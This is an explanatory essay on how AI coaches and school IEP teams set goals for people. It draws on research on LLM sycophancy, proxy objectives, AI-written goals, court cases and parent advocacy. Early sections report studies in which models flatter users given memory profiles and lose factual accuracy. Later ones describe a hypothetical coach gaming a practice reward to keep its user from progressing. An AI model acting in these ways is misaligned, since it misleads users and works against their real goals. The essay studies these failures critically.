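A profile of the user gives a system more to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of this with real people. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't at least hint that the poster was wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

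| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, instructions alone also seemed to put people off a chatbot's advice. Knowledge of the user did have an effect on political topics, where explanations moved closer to a student's views only if the model could work out those views.

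Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt the model into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect isn't just due to the extra text. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Placing a long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the combined effect to 2.4 points.

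*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief could distort an answer, and the median model failed 97 percent of them. But an automated search had selected the cases for triggering this failure, and a model failed a case if any of its three attempts was bad. The result shows that almost every model can fail this way, while the 7-point average is a better guide to how much a profile changes a model's behavior. Neither figure measures how often this happens in everyday use, because both studies wrote their messages to provoke the problem.

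Memory can also make a model's factual answers less accurate. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 percent of factual questions correctly without memory, but between 56 and 63 percent with the seven memory systems, which brought up the user's mistaken beliefs.

Withholding memories reduces flattery but also makes models worse at using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only those memories whose wording was close to the question. The strictest setting cut flattery failures from 88 to 14 percent, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97 percent of the time, up from 20. Telling a model to be careful with memory involves a similar tradeoff. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, this instruction made DeepSeek-V4-Flash better at putting evidence ahead of a user's preferences but 13 to 21 points worse at using preferences when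 it should have.

### Several measures and a test without help

Suppose the inspection reports Marta writes with her coach met 6 checklist items in January and 9 in June. She gives the coach five stars, and her manager is pleased. But nobody has checked the reports she writes alone. Those met 4 items in both months, so she hasn't learned to write better reports without the coach.

The company could add more measures, such as how much of each report she wrote herself. In the recommendation example, true utility starts at 16. It ends at 10 when the proxy counts one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three, and 20, the best possible value, with all four. The proxy therefore has to count at least three attributes to improve on the starting point.

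Using several measures works only if they don't all miss the same thing. OpenAI's standard evaluations, thumbs-up ratings and user trial all looked good. Marta's star ratings, her manager's opinion and the quality of her submitted reports would also agree, because all three depend on work the coach did.

An extra measure can even do harm if it rewards a step toward the goal as though it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight confusion of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose the coach earns 100 points when Marta passes her unaided test and 5 points for every evening she practices, because practice leads to skill. Once she passes, she'll probably stop practicing. Twenty more evenings of practice earn as many points as a pass, so over a long enough period the coach earns the most by keeping her practicing but never ready to pass.

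The unaided test in Marta's original objective is the most useful remedy for her, because it measures what the other numbers don't. Her score of 4 in June would show the problem immediately. But the test is noisy. If a report's score typically varies by 1.5 items by chance, the 95 percent margin on a change between three reports in January and three in June is about 2.4 items. The test could detect the four-item gain she hoped for, but probably not a one-item gain.

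A coach trained on unaided scores might also drill her on the ten checklist items and ignore everything else that makes a report useful. The company should therefore keep at least one check out of training, such as asking a colleague now and then whether he could act on her report without calling her. A school could likewise use the Friday timings to guide Owen's teaching and set aside a science passage for December.

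### Waiting and reviewing

Some effects appear only later. Another test in September, after a summer without the coach, would show whether Marta had learned a skill or crammed for June. Immediate reactions are a weak guide to this. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI admitted putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

But a later score reflects even more of what else happened to Marta. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 while the variance in true benefit stays at 1, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true benefit falls from a half to a fifth. Delayed outcomes are therefore better for comparing versions of the coach in a trial than for judging what it did for Marta. The company would also have to follow up with people who quit, since the coach may have helped them least.

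Regular review has some support in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model by letting the human replace the proxy at fixed intervals. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and quality are scarce and have the highest sensitivity, so the proxy is right to count them. By the middle of the table, all four attributes have equal sensitivity. After that, diversity and well-being have higher sensitivity, and a designer who reviewed the system then would stop it or change the proxy.

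If the human always chooses the attributes that are most sensitive at the time, true utility improves between reviews. The proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. An annual review may therefore suit a child's reading better than it suits a coach that talks to Marta every evening. The company could ask her once a month whether her goal has changed and have her write one report unaided. Because a single report is noisy, the company shouldn't change much in response to it.

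A review also has to remove the old goal. With one of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested, the smaller model answered correctly 53 percent of the time when the system retrieved only the user's new preference, and 26 percent when it also retrieved the old one. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but deleting the old entry takes little effort. Asking the model to reconsider is not a substitute for deleting it. When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?", DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on average in all four setups they tried.

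### Reading the goal as evidence

All of these remedies improve the measure or replace it. Another approach is to stop treating the written goal as a complete statement of what the person wants. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a formal version called inverse reward design. The designer of a robot might write a reward for crossing grass and dirt without ever thinking of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk straight into lava, since nothing in the reward counts against it. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places she had in mind:

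$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward she wrote and $r^*$ is what she really wants. Many different wishes about lava would have led her to write the same reward, so the robot stays uncertain about $r^*$ and goes around the lava.

Suppose Marta had typed only "I want better inspection reports." Before AI, she would have had to write better to get better reports, so the sentence would have covered both goals. With a coach that can write the whole report, we can no longer tell from the sentence whether she wants the writing skill or only the reports. Say the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that she would choose these words 80 percent of the time if she wanted only the reports and 40 percent of the time if she wanted the skill. The chance that she wants only the reports is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds.

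| Coach's response | Value if she wants reports | Value if she wants the skill | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paragraph | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Corrected draft with comments | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Ask her, then do what suits her answer | 10 | 10 | 10, less the bother of asking |

A coach that acted on the likelier meaning would give Marta the finished paragraph. The corrected draft is slightly better because it is useful whichever she meant, and asking her is better still unless her annoyance at the question takes away more than 3 points. The main weakness of this approach is that all these values are invented. The developer has to decide which wishes are possible and how likely each one is, and if they never consider that Marta might want to learn, the coach can't infer it from any amount of evidence.

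A company could also use "what she really meant" as an excuse to overrule Marta. IEP teams can make the same mistake when they explain away a goal that parents insisted on. The coach should therefore ask Marta when it is unsure what she wants, and show her its interpretation so that she can correct it. If she says she only wants the reports done, the coach should write them, and the lack of improvement in her unaided score would no longer count against the coach.

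## Who writes the goals

An AI coach that asks Marta what she wants still has to turn her answer into an objective. It could easily write a neater one than she would, with a date, conditions and a criterion, but she might then ignore it. A stranger can judge how well a goal is written, but only the person herself can report whether it feels like her own, a feeling called psychological ownership. Psychologists trace that feeling to putting effort into something, knowing it well and having control over it. People do all three when they write their own goals, but may do none of them when they accept a finished goal from a machine.

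### Better goals, less action

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, compared goals that people wrote for themselves with goals that a language model wrote for them. They registered their main predictions in advance and recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet made a New Year's resolution. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals and wrote three of their own. For each person in the other group, GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals based on the reflection, and the person retyped them word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

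Participants rated their goals from 1 to 7. The ownership score combined their ratings of four statements, such as "I feel like these are my goals". Another language model graded each goal from 1 to 5 on how well it met the SMART criteria.

| Measure | Self-written goals | Model-written goals | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
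| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance ("what I truly want") | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of reaching the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | Not significant |

Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap in quality, so the gap wasn't simply due to the grading model's bias toward machine-written text. The gap of 2.26 is so large partly because the model's goals scored so alike, with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.60 for the goals people wrote themselves. Ownership scores varied far more in the model's group than in the other group and averaged close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that some people felt the model's goals were theirs while others rejected them.

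Two weeks later, 332 participants returned, in similar proportions from both groups. Those who had written their own goals remembered them better, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. In the self-written group, 72.8 percent had also taken at least one concrete step toward two or more of their goals, compared with 46.6 percent in the other group. Participants' sense of ownership over the model's goals had barely changed over the two weeks.

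On average, people acted on 1.95 of three self-written goals and 1.43 of three model-written ones. If goals help only when people act on them, each model-written goal that people acted on would have to help 36 percent more (1.95/1.43) to make up the difference. That is possible, because a precise goal may lead to better-chosen actions. But Chi and colleagues measured only whether people said they had taken a step, and two weeks is too short to show who reached their goals.

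### The wording and the choice of goal

The model chose the goals as well as wording them, so we can't conclude that people dislike goals in a machine's words. The reflection asked people about their past year, not their plans, so the model had to guess what they wanted next. Someone who wrote about a year of caring for her father might have received a goal about exercise when she was hoping to find a job. She would rate that goal as unimportant whoever had written it. People who write their own goals can also pick something they have already started, which makes it easier to report a step two weeks later.

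A follow-up experiment could separate the two explanations by having everyone choose three aims and letting a model write the final wording for half of them. If the gap disappeared, a developer could safely leave the wording to the model.

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ownership. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between the groups would remain if people felt equal ownership. Ownership accounted for 84 to 108 percent of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence. A figure above 100 means the remaining difference slightly favored the model's goals. SMART quality accounted for none of these differences. Ownership accounted for 32 percent of the difference in action, and the confidence interval for that effect nearly reached zero.

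This analysis is suggestive, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel ownership. People rated their ownership before they had a chance to act, so their actions can't have caused the ratings. But a badly chosen goal would lower ownership, commitment and action together, so the choice of goal could still explain the link between them.

The loss was larger for people with low self-efficacy, meaning little confidence in their general ability to handle what they take on. Model-written goals lowered ownership, which in turn reduced commitment by an estimated 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above. Earlier research suggests that less confident people are also the most likely to ask AI for help. But self-efficacy explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in ownership beyond what other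 factors explained, so a developer couldn't use it to predict reliably who would reject a goal.

The results apply more directly to Marta than to Owen because she has to do the practicing herself, as the participants did. Owen didn't write his reading goal, and whether anyone acts on it depends mostly on his teacher. If authorship matters for an eight-year-old's goal, the teacher's sense of ownership may matter most, but the experiment didn't test goals that one person pursues for another.

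### Deciding before the meeting

People can also help write a goal and still have no control over what happens next. Zachary Deal, an autistic boy in Hamilton County, Tennessee, was three when his parents and the school district wrote his first IEP in 1997. That year his parents began teaching him at home with an intensive one-to-one program of applied behavior analysis (ABA), which uses highly structured teaching and constant data collection. He made impressive progress, but the district repeatedly refused his parents' requests to pay for the program.

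In *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004), Zachary's parents attended every meeting, argued for an applied behavior analysis (ABA) program, and contributed to his goals and the descriptions of his present levels. The trial judge thought this was enough participation. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, concluding that the district had an unofficial policy of refusing ABA programs, whatever the child's needs. One staff member had told the parents that "the powers that be" were not implementing ABA programs, and another had told them that they couldn't ask questions at a meeting.

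Lawyers call this predetermination, meaning that the district settles the plan before the parents have had a real chance to influence it. The district would offer the same services whatever the parents said, even if they presented evidence that ought to persuade an open-minded team. The court held that predetermination had denied Zachary a free appropriate public education because it deprived his parents of meaningful participation. The court didn't have to decide whether ABA was the better method to reach that conclusion.

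The rule lets school staff form opinions before a meeting, bring suggestions, consider costs and turn parents down. An outsider may find it hard to tell a firm opinion from a closed mind. The administrative judge who first heard the Deals' case found predetermination. The trial judge disagreed, but didn't explicitly reject any of the underlying facts.

The Sixth Circuit gave little weight to the parents' help with the goals, because the district couldn't show that the parents had influenced the services. Marta could be in a similar position if she wrote every word of her June objective after the company had already trained her coach to offer finished paragraphs.

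A developer can test for this far more easily than a court can, by giving the coach the same weak draft many times, changing only the user's stated goal, and comparing the answers. If users who want to learn get the same finished paragraph as users who want to save time, their goals have no effect. A friendlier introduction to the same paragraph shouldn't count as a difference. Some answers, such as a correction to a wrong date, should stay the same, so the developer has to test cases where the goal should matter.

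### Students at their own meetings

Owen joined his IEP meeting for the last ten minutes, by which time the adults had probably agreed on his goal. Teenagers have a stronger legal right to attend, since schools must invite them from age 16 at the latest, according to *It's My Meeting!* (2020). In the middle and high school meetings that James Martin and colleagues observed for a 2006 study, students did about 3 percent of the talking and special education teachers did about half.

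Martin and colleagues also ran a trial of the Self-Directed IEP, a set of lessons that teach students to lead the meeting. Students learn to introduce the people present, report on last year's goals, propose new ones and handle disagreement. Those who had the lessons opened, led and spoke in their meetings more than students who hadn't. This shows that students can learn to take part and that their usual silence is due at least partly to a lack of training, but not that they later pursued their goals more actively.

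The evidence on later outcomes is weaker. The survey of 36 southwestern districts linked student involvement to better results after students left school, but it was too small and indirect to show that involvement caused them. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US Education Department's research arm, notes that most earlier studies of student involvement used small, unrepresentative samples.

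Scheef, Yeager and Deardorff (2024), in *Barriers to Implementing Student-Led IEPs*, write that traditional teacher-led plans typically give students few opportunities to participate meaningfully. A student can also lead a meeting without writing any of the goals, for example by reading out ones that adults chose the week before. The IRIS Center's *Student Involvement in the IEP Process* recommends involving students before the meeting, in the assessments and in developing the goals, and after it, in judging their own progress. Even Owen could do some of this. Someone could ask him which schoolwork he most wants to manage alone, and he might well mention the science worksheets that his reading goal doesn't cover.

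A reviewer could compare the draft that staff brought to the meeting with the final plan and check what changed because of something the student said. A school may have good reasons for changing nothing in one plan, but if nothing changes in a hundred plans, the students are probably attending the meetings without helping to write the plans.

### Teachers who draft with AI

AI models increasingly write the drafts that staff bring. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, surveyed 275 special education teachers in the summer of 2025. Blad reported that 57 percent had used AI in the previous school year to help with IEPs or with accommodation plans under another disability law, up from 39 percent the year before. Fifteen percent had used it to write an entire plan, up from 8 percent. The margin of error on the 57 percent is about 6 points, so the increase is probably real. The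 15 percent is a share of teachers, not plans, and includes anyone who had AI write even one plan.

AI appeals to teachers mainly because it saves time. In the 2024–25 school year, 45 states reported shortages of special education teachers, according to Michigan Public (2026). The researcher Elizabeth Bettini has found that these teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management. Casey Celeste, a teacher interviewed for Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), said that a solid IEP takes four to six hours without AI and less than half as long with it. For a teacher who writes 20 plans a year, that would save more than 40 hours. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reported a similar saving across a district.

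AI-drafted goals don't seem to be written any worse than teachers' own. Danielle Waterfield and colleagues asked experienced special education teachers to write goals from a student's profile, then to use ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. Edutopia reports that ratings of the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity and measurability, did not differ significantly. The two sets may still differ in quality, because a study with too few goals can miss a real difference.

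Beginners may gain more from AI help than experts do. In Rakap's small trial of novice teachers, the ChatGPT group's goals covered autistic children's particular strengths and needs more fully than the control group's did. But results may depend heavily on the task. Liu cites an evaluation of AI-generated speech therapy plans in which ratings ranged from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations".

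Ratings of text can't show whether a teacher will keep returning to a goal that a chatbot drafted, or how much of the goal is the teacher's own work. *Goals, Properly Technical* (Hammond, 2026), a dissertation on special education teachers who used ChatGPT, lists the lack of data on their revisions as a limitation. A teacher who rewrites most of a draft may feel much more responsible for it than one who changes only the child's initials.

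Critics worry that AI will fill plans with generic goals, a problem that predates AI. IEP software has long offered menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, a researcher reviewing 1,100 plans written before consumer chatbots, told Blad that she can often tell when one teacher wrote several of them because the wording repeats. AI may help if the teacher gives it detailed observations. If the teacher provides only a diagnosis and a grade level, AI will probably produce a goal for a typical child with that diagnosis, and the fluent wording will make the lack of personalization harder to notice.

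Privacy is a more immediate legal problem. Teachers can break privacy law by entering a child's test results into an unapproved chatbot. Celeste sensibly leaves out names, but a page of details about the only nonverbal seven-year-old in a small school may still identify him. Coleman considers district-approved tools safer because the district is supposed to check how they protect data. Companies now market automated IEP generators to schools. The Foo Law Lab (2025) at Georgetown University examined these products in a report for state attorneys general, who enforce privacy and consumer protection laws.

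Better software could reduce both problems, but it can't make up for a conversation that never took place. Although an AI draft isn't predetermination if the team is willing to change it, parents may hesitate to question a plan that already looks finished. A teacher who saves three hours may not spend any of that time talking to the family. In the same survey, 64 percent of 336 parents of children with plans thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to develop them. That suggests they would welcome the help, though they may not have been thinking of a plan written entirely by AI.

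States give different advice on using AI to write IEPs. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* says that schools should inform families when AI helps develop an IEP. Blad reported that Georgia's guidance tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs. Coleman and Waterfield recommend telling the team which content is AI-generated and documenting the edits.

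A ban would avoid the risks but also deprive overworked teachers of real help. The order of work may matter more than whether AI takes part. A team could first hear from Owen's parents that he skips science worksheets, agree to work on that problem, and only then have AI turn it into a measurable goal. If AI drafts the goal first, it may produce another reading-speed target, because his test scores are already in the file.

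### Drafting, asking and offering options

Marta may be too tired to write an objective, or may not know what a good one looks like. Her coach could help in several ways:

| Method | What the coach does | What Marta decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes an objective from her past messages | Whether to accept it | She accepts it and forgets it |
| Ask | Asks what was hardest about her last report and what she wants to do alone by June | The aim and most of the wording | She gives up halfway through the questions |
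| Offer options | Suggests faster reports, fewer errors or unaided reports | Which aim to choose | The aim she wants is missing |
| Edit | Suggests a date and a criterion for a goal she has roughly written | The aim and the final wording | The edit changes what she meant |

Chi and colleagues describe two 2026 studies by Schimpf and colleagues on using AI to ask people about their goals. In one, chatbots that guided people through writing their goals improved the goals' quality but didn't increase commitment or the intention to act. In the other, people with an AI coach for career goals made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but no more than people who answered a matched written questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the questions, which a developer could put on a simple form.

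Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write the first draft and the model suggest revisions. Research on AI-assisted writing indirectly supports this, since people feel more ownership of a text when they have more influence over it. But their experiment compared only goals written entirely by the user with goals written entirely by AI, so they leave open whether writing a goal together with AI preserves ownership.

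Editing a goal can also lose what the person wanted. Suppose Marta writes, "I want to stop dreading my reports," and the coach turns this into a goal of meeting eight checklist items by June 30. The new version would score much better on the SMART criteria, but she could reach it and still dread every report. The coach should keep her sentence next to the measurable version and ask whether reaching the measurable goal would give her what she asked for.

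Choosing goals from a menu takes users less effort than writing their own, but whoever writes the menu can decide the outcome in advance. If the company leaves out "write reports without the coach" because people who reach that goal cancel their subscriptions, Marta is free to choose, but only among goals that suit the company. A menu should at least let her reject every option and write her own goal.

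For most people, the best starting point seems to be asking a few questions and then helping with the wording. It is harder to decide what to do for people who won't answer the questions. The experiment required everyone in one group to write three goals, which many people would never do at home, and it had no group without goals. Nearly half of the people with model-written goals acted on at least two of them. Someone who would otherwise have no goal may therefore be better off with one the model drafts, even if she would have done better with one she wrote herself.

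Some people can't write goals or answer such questions. A young child or an adult with a severe cognitive disability may still show preferences by choosing between pictures or refusing an activity. AI can suggest ways to offer these choices. Celeste already asks ChatGPT for activities that would let her nonverbal students show what they know. Interpreting the response requires someone who knows the person, so a system with only usage logs should let a parent or another representative write the goal.

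Marta, on the other hand, may be able to set a goal but not want one. If the coach needs an objective, it can write a provisional one, tell her it is a guess, and ask again in two weeks.

Chi and colleagues suggest asking users, "Does this feel like your goal?" and revising the goal with them if they say no. The question is useful, but a company that rewarded its coach for a yes would soon find easy ways to get one, such as letting people change a single word. The company would learn more by asking Marta two weeks later, without showing her the text, what her goal is and what she has done about it.

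## Who speaks for the person

Asking Marta her goal does her little good unless somebody can object when the coach ignores it. In special education, that person is an advocate, who speaks for the child when the team writes the plan or when a dispute follows. The advocate is usually a parent, but others can fill the role, and not all advocates owe loyalty to the child.

### Five kinds of advocate

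| Who speaks | Whose interests they should serve | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The child's, though the parent also has legal rights of their own | Exhaustion, or hopes the child doesn't share |
| Lay advocate, a trained helper without a law license | Those of the family that asked for help | No national license or code of conduct |
| Lawyer | The client's, who is usually the parent | The client and the child may disagree |
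| Surrogate parent, whom the state assigns when it can't find a parent or has custody of the child | The child's | May barely know the child |
| Student who has come of age | Their own | Little practice at objecting |

The surrogate parent is the only one of these whose independence IDEA spells out. A surrogate can't work for the school district, the state education agency or any other agency involved in the child's education or care. This excludes a teacher who has known the child for six years, even when the alternative is a volunteer who met him last week. Congress evidently thought a conflict of interest was worse than not knowing the child, which the volunteer can fix by spending time with him.

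An advocate needs to know the rules, know the person and be ready to object. When Owen had gained only three words by March, his mother needed to know that she could ask for a change without waiting for the December meeting. She also needed to know about the science worksheets, which his goal left out. She had to be willing to tell a room full of professionals that their plan wasn't working. Parents usually know the child best, and lawyers know the rules. Speaking to Vanderbilt Health, Meghan Burke, who studies advocacy training and has an autistic child, described the readiness to object: "when someone says 'no,' how you can push past that". Her example was a federal disability benefit that two thirds of people are denied when they first apply.

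### The Winkelmans go to court without a lawyer

Jacob Winkelman was a six-year-old autistic boy in Parma, Ohio. His parents thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school at their own expense. After losing at two levels of administrative review, they sued in federal court without a lawyer. The Sixth Circuit said it would dismiss their appeal unless they hired one. It reasoned that the right to an appropriate education belonged "to the child alone", so the parents were representing someone else, which only a lawyer may do.

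The New York Times reported that many other parents couldn't afford or find a lawyer, and that school districts were increasingly taking parents to court for practicing law without a license.

In *Jacob Winkelman v. Parma City School District* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents, holding that IDEA gives parents "independent, enforceable rights", including a right to an appropriate education for their child, so they can argue their own case. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion pointed to the statute's language about protecting the rights of children "and parents of such children", and noted that parents help decide what the plan contains as well as how the team writes it. He also worried that letting parents sue only over procedure and private school fees would be unfair, because a family that couldn't pay the fees in advance might have no way into court without a lawyer.

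The justices all agreed that parents have some rights of their own, but Education Week reported that they split 7–2 on whether these include a right to the child's education itself. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought that right obviously belonged to the child, "for it is he who receives the education". He wrote that parents have an interest in the education but not a right to it. He also thought that lawyers screen out weak cases, and that weak cases filed by parents without lawyers would burden schools and courts.

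Scalia seems more convincing on whose education it is, and Kennedy on what happens to a child whose parents can't enforce anything. The majority gave parents a right of their own alongside the child's, which avoided choosing between the two views. It did not decide whether parents may also present the *child's* claims without a lawyer.

### When parent and child disagree

Jacob and his parents were on the same side, but Caleb, a hypothetical 17-year-old, disagrees with his. He wants to take auto repair in the regular high school and get a job. His parents want him to stay in a small separate class, where nobody bullies him. Both positions are reasonable, and an advocate who "speaks for the family" can't represent both.

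Until Caleb comes of age, his parents have most of the formal power. The school has to take his preferences and interests into account, but his parents give or refuse consent and decide whether to file a complaint. A lawyer they hire will normally take instructions from them. The team may not learn what Caleb wants unless he tells them or a teacher speaks for him.

IDEA lets each state transfer the parents' rights to the student at the age of majority, which is 18 in most states. Caleb now makes the decisions, though the school must still send his parents the required notices. The rights don't transfer if a court has found the student legally incompetent. If a student hasn't been found incompetent but can't give informed consent, a state that transfers rights must have a way to appoint a parent or someone else to represent him.

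This is a sudden change for a young man who may never have spoken for more than a minute at one of his own meetings. An earlier, gradual handover would probably serve him better. His parents could let him decide about the auto repair class at 16, while they can still help him if it goes badly.

The same split occurs in AI whenever the customer isn't the user. If the city pays for Marta's AI writing coach, her manager may want fast reports while she wants to learn. A developer who asks the customer for the objective will hear only from the manager.

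### What happens when parents learn to advocate

The best test of advocacy training is a randomized trial of ASSIST, a course for parents of autistic people aged 16 to 26. The trial, reported in *Effects of a parent advocacy intervention on service access* (Taylor, DaWalt and colleagues, 2025), included 185 parents in Illinois, Tennessee and Wisconsin. About half took a weekly two-hour class for 12 weeks, in which local experts explained benefits, health insurance, jobs, housing and how to pursue them, and answered questions. The other parents received the same written materials on the same schedule, but no class.

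The class made parents better informed. In *Improving parents' ability to advocate for services for youth with autism*, Taylor, DaWalt and colleagues report that parents who took it gained about 1.6 points more than the other group on a 22-question knowledge test and 0.19 points more on a five-point rating of their own advocacy skills. Parents who started with the least knowledge and confidence gained the most.

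That didn't clearly get their children more help. The researchers interviewed parents six and 12 months after the class, and analyzed answers from the 170 who responded at least once. They counted government programs, such as disability benefits and Medicaid, and direct services, such as counseling and transportation. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the class group tended to receive more than the group with written materials. The 95 percent intervals are in parentheses.

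| Outcome | After six months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Government programs, all families | 1.11 (0.62–1.97) | 1.24 (0.69–2.22) |
| Direct services, all families | 1.46 (0.84–2.54) | 0.85 (0.49–1.48) |
| Government programs, youth who had left high school | 3.81 (1.34–10.82) | 1.37 (0.51–3.73) |
| Direct services, youth who had left high school | 1.67 (0.69–4.04) | 0.57 (0.23–1.43) |

The only significant effect was on government programs for the 69 young people who had already left high school, and it had faded by 12 months. It makes sense that the class would help this group most, because many adult programs don't accept people still in school. The researchers had also planned to look at this group before they saw the results. But they examined four subgroups, two outcomes and two dates, for 16 results in all. If the class did nothing and the results were independent, there would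 still be a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one "significant" effect. Parents also knew whether they had taken the class, and those who had may have learned to recognize programs that other parents forgot to report.

The trial does not show that advocacy is useless. Both groups received more government programs over time, and the written materials may explain much of that increase, though without an untreated group nobody can be sure. The intervals are also wide enough to include a substantial benefit. The trial took place during the pandemic, when offices were closed and a family that won funding for a support worker might not find one to hire.

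Moser, DaWalt and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of a Parent Advocacy Intervention on Service Access*, looked again at 138 of these parents to see whether their child had received at least one service that they had needed but lacked at the start. The class did better than written materials only for parents who began with high confidence in their advocacy skills (the top 22 percent) or a strong sense of empowerment (the top 23 percent). Parents' initial knowledge made no detectable difference. So the least confident parents learned the most, but the most confident seem to have been the ones who used the class to get services. The sample is small for this kind of analysis, and 71 percent of the parents had at least a bachelor's degree. If the pattern is real, though, a course open to everyone could widen the gap between families, and readiness to object may matter more than additional written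 information about the rules.

Training can also have a downside. *A pilot evaluation of an advocacy programme* (Burke, Lee and Rios, 2019) compared 17 mothers who took a 36-hour advocacy course with 17 on a waiting list. The trained mothers gained knowledge of special education and a greater sense of control over their lives, but their partnership with the school got worse. The effect on the partnership was as large as the effect on knowledge. Perhaps the mothers started arguments that hurt the relationship, or perhaps they learned that the school had been breaking rules and rated the partnership lower. Surveys of 34 mothers can't distinguish these explanations. A good relationship is worth little if the school isn't teaching the child, but a mother who needs the teacher's cooperation every day has reason to care about it.

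Smaller studies also found gains in knowledge. In *Testing an Advocacy Program to Improve Service Access Among Latino Families*, Burke, Ramos‐Torres and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Latino families of autistic youth to an advocacy program for parents or a waiting list. Among the 30 participants they analyzed, those in the program learned more about adult services and did more advocacy. Burke's team has also trained 19 parents with little money or schooling to help other families like theirs. These parents became more active in advocating for others, but the team has yet to run a trial of whether this helps the other families' children. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people can learn to advocate, but much weaker evidence that the person they speak for gets more support as a result.

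### Who gets an advocate

In the 2016–17 school year, people filed 35,142 mediation requests, hearing requests and complaints to state agencies under IDEA, about one for every 190 students in special education. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported these figures in *IDEA Dispute Resolution Activity in Selected States Varied Based on School Districts' Characteristics* (2019). Families in the District of Columbia filed 252 hearing requests per 10,000 students, while families in Nebraska filed fewer than one. Differences in school quality can't explain a gap that large, so filing rates must depend heavily on local habits and on how easily parents can find lawyers.

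In Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania, GAO compared very high-income districts, where at most 10 percent of students qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, with very low-income districts, where at least 90 percent did. In all five states, a larger share of the very high-income districts had at least one mediation or hearing request, and they generally had more such requests per student. The pattern for complaints to the state was less consistent. In one state, very low-income districts had a much higher rate of these complaints, enough to make their rate slightly higher across the five states combined.

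Race didn't follow the same pattern as income. Districts where at least 90 percent of students were Black or Hispanic were less likely to have any disputes than districts where at most 10 percent were, but generally had more disputes per student. That can happen when disputes are concentrated in a few districts.

These figures describe districts, so they can't show which families filed. But they fit the accounts of parents' organizations and officials, who told GAO that parents have trouble paying lawyers and expert witnesses, can't get time off work for hearings, and hesitate to start a dispute with a district that has more money and knows more. When families did file, GAO found no consistent difference in results between richer and poorer districts. The inequality may therefore come mostly from who objects, although families in poor districts may file only when their case is especially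 strong.

Parents can get free help from parent centers, which the Education Department funds to explain the law, and from federally funded protection and advocacy agencies, which give legal support to people who have had little access to it. But a parent has to know that something is wrong before she calls either one.

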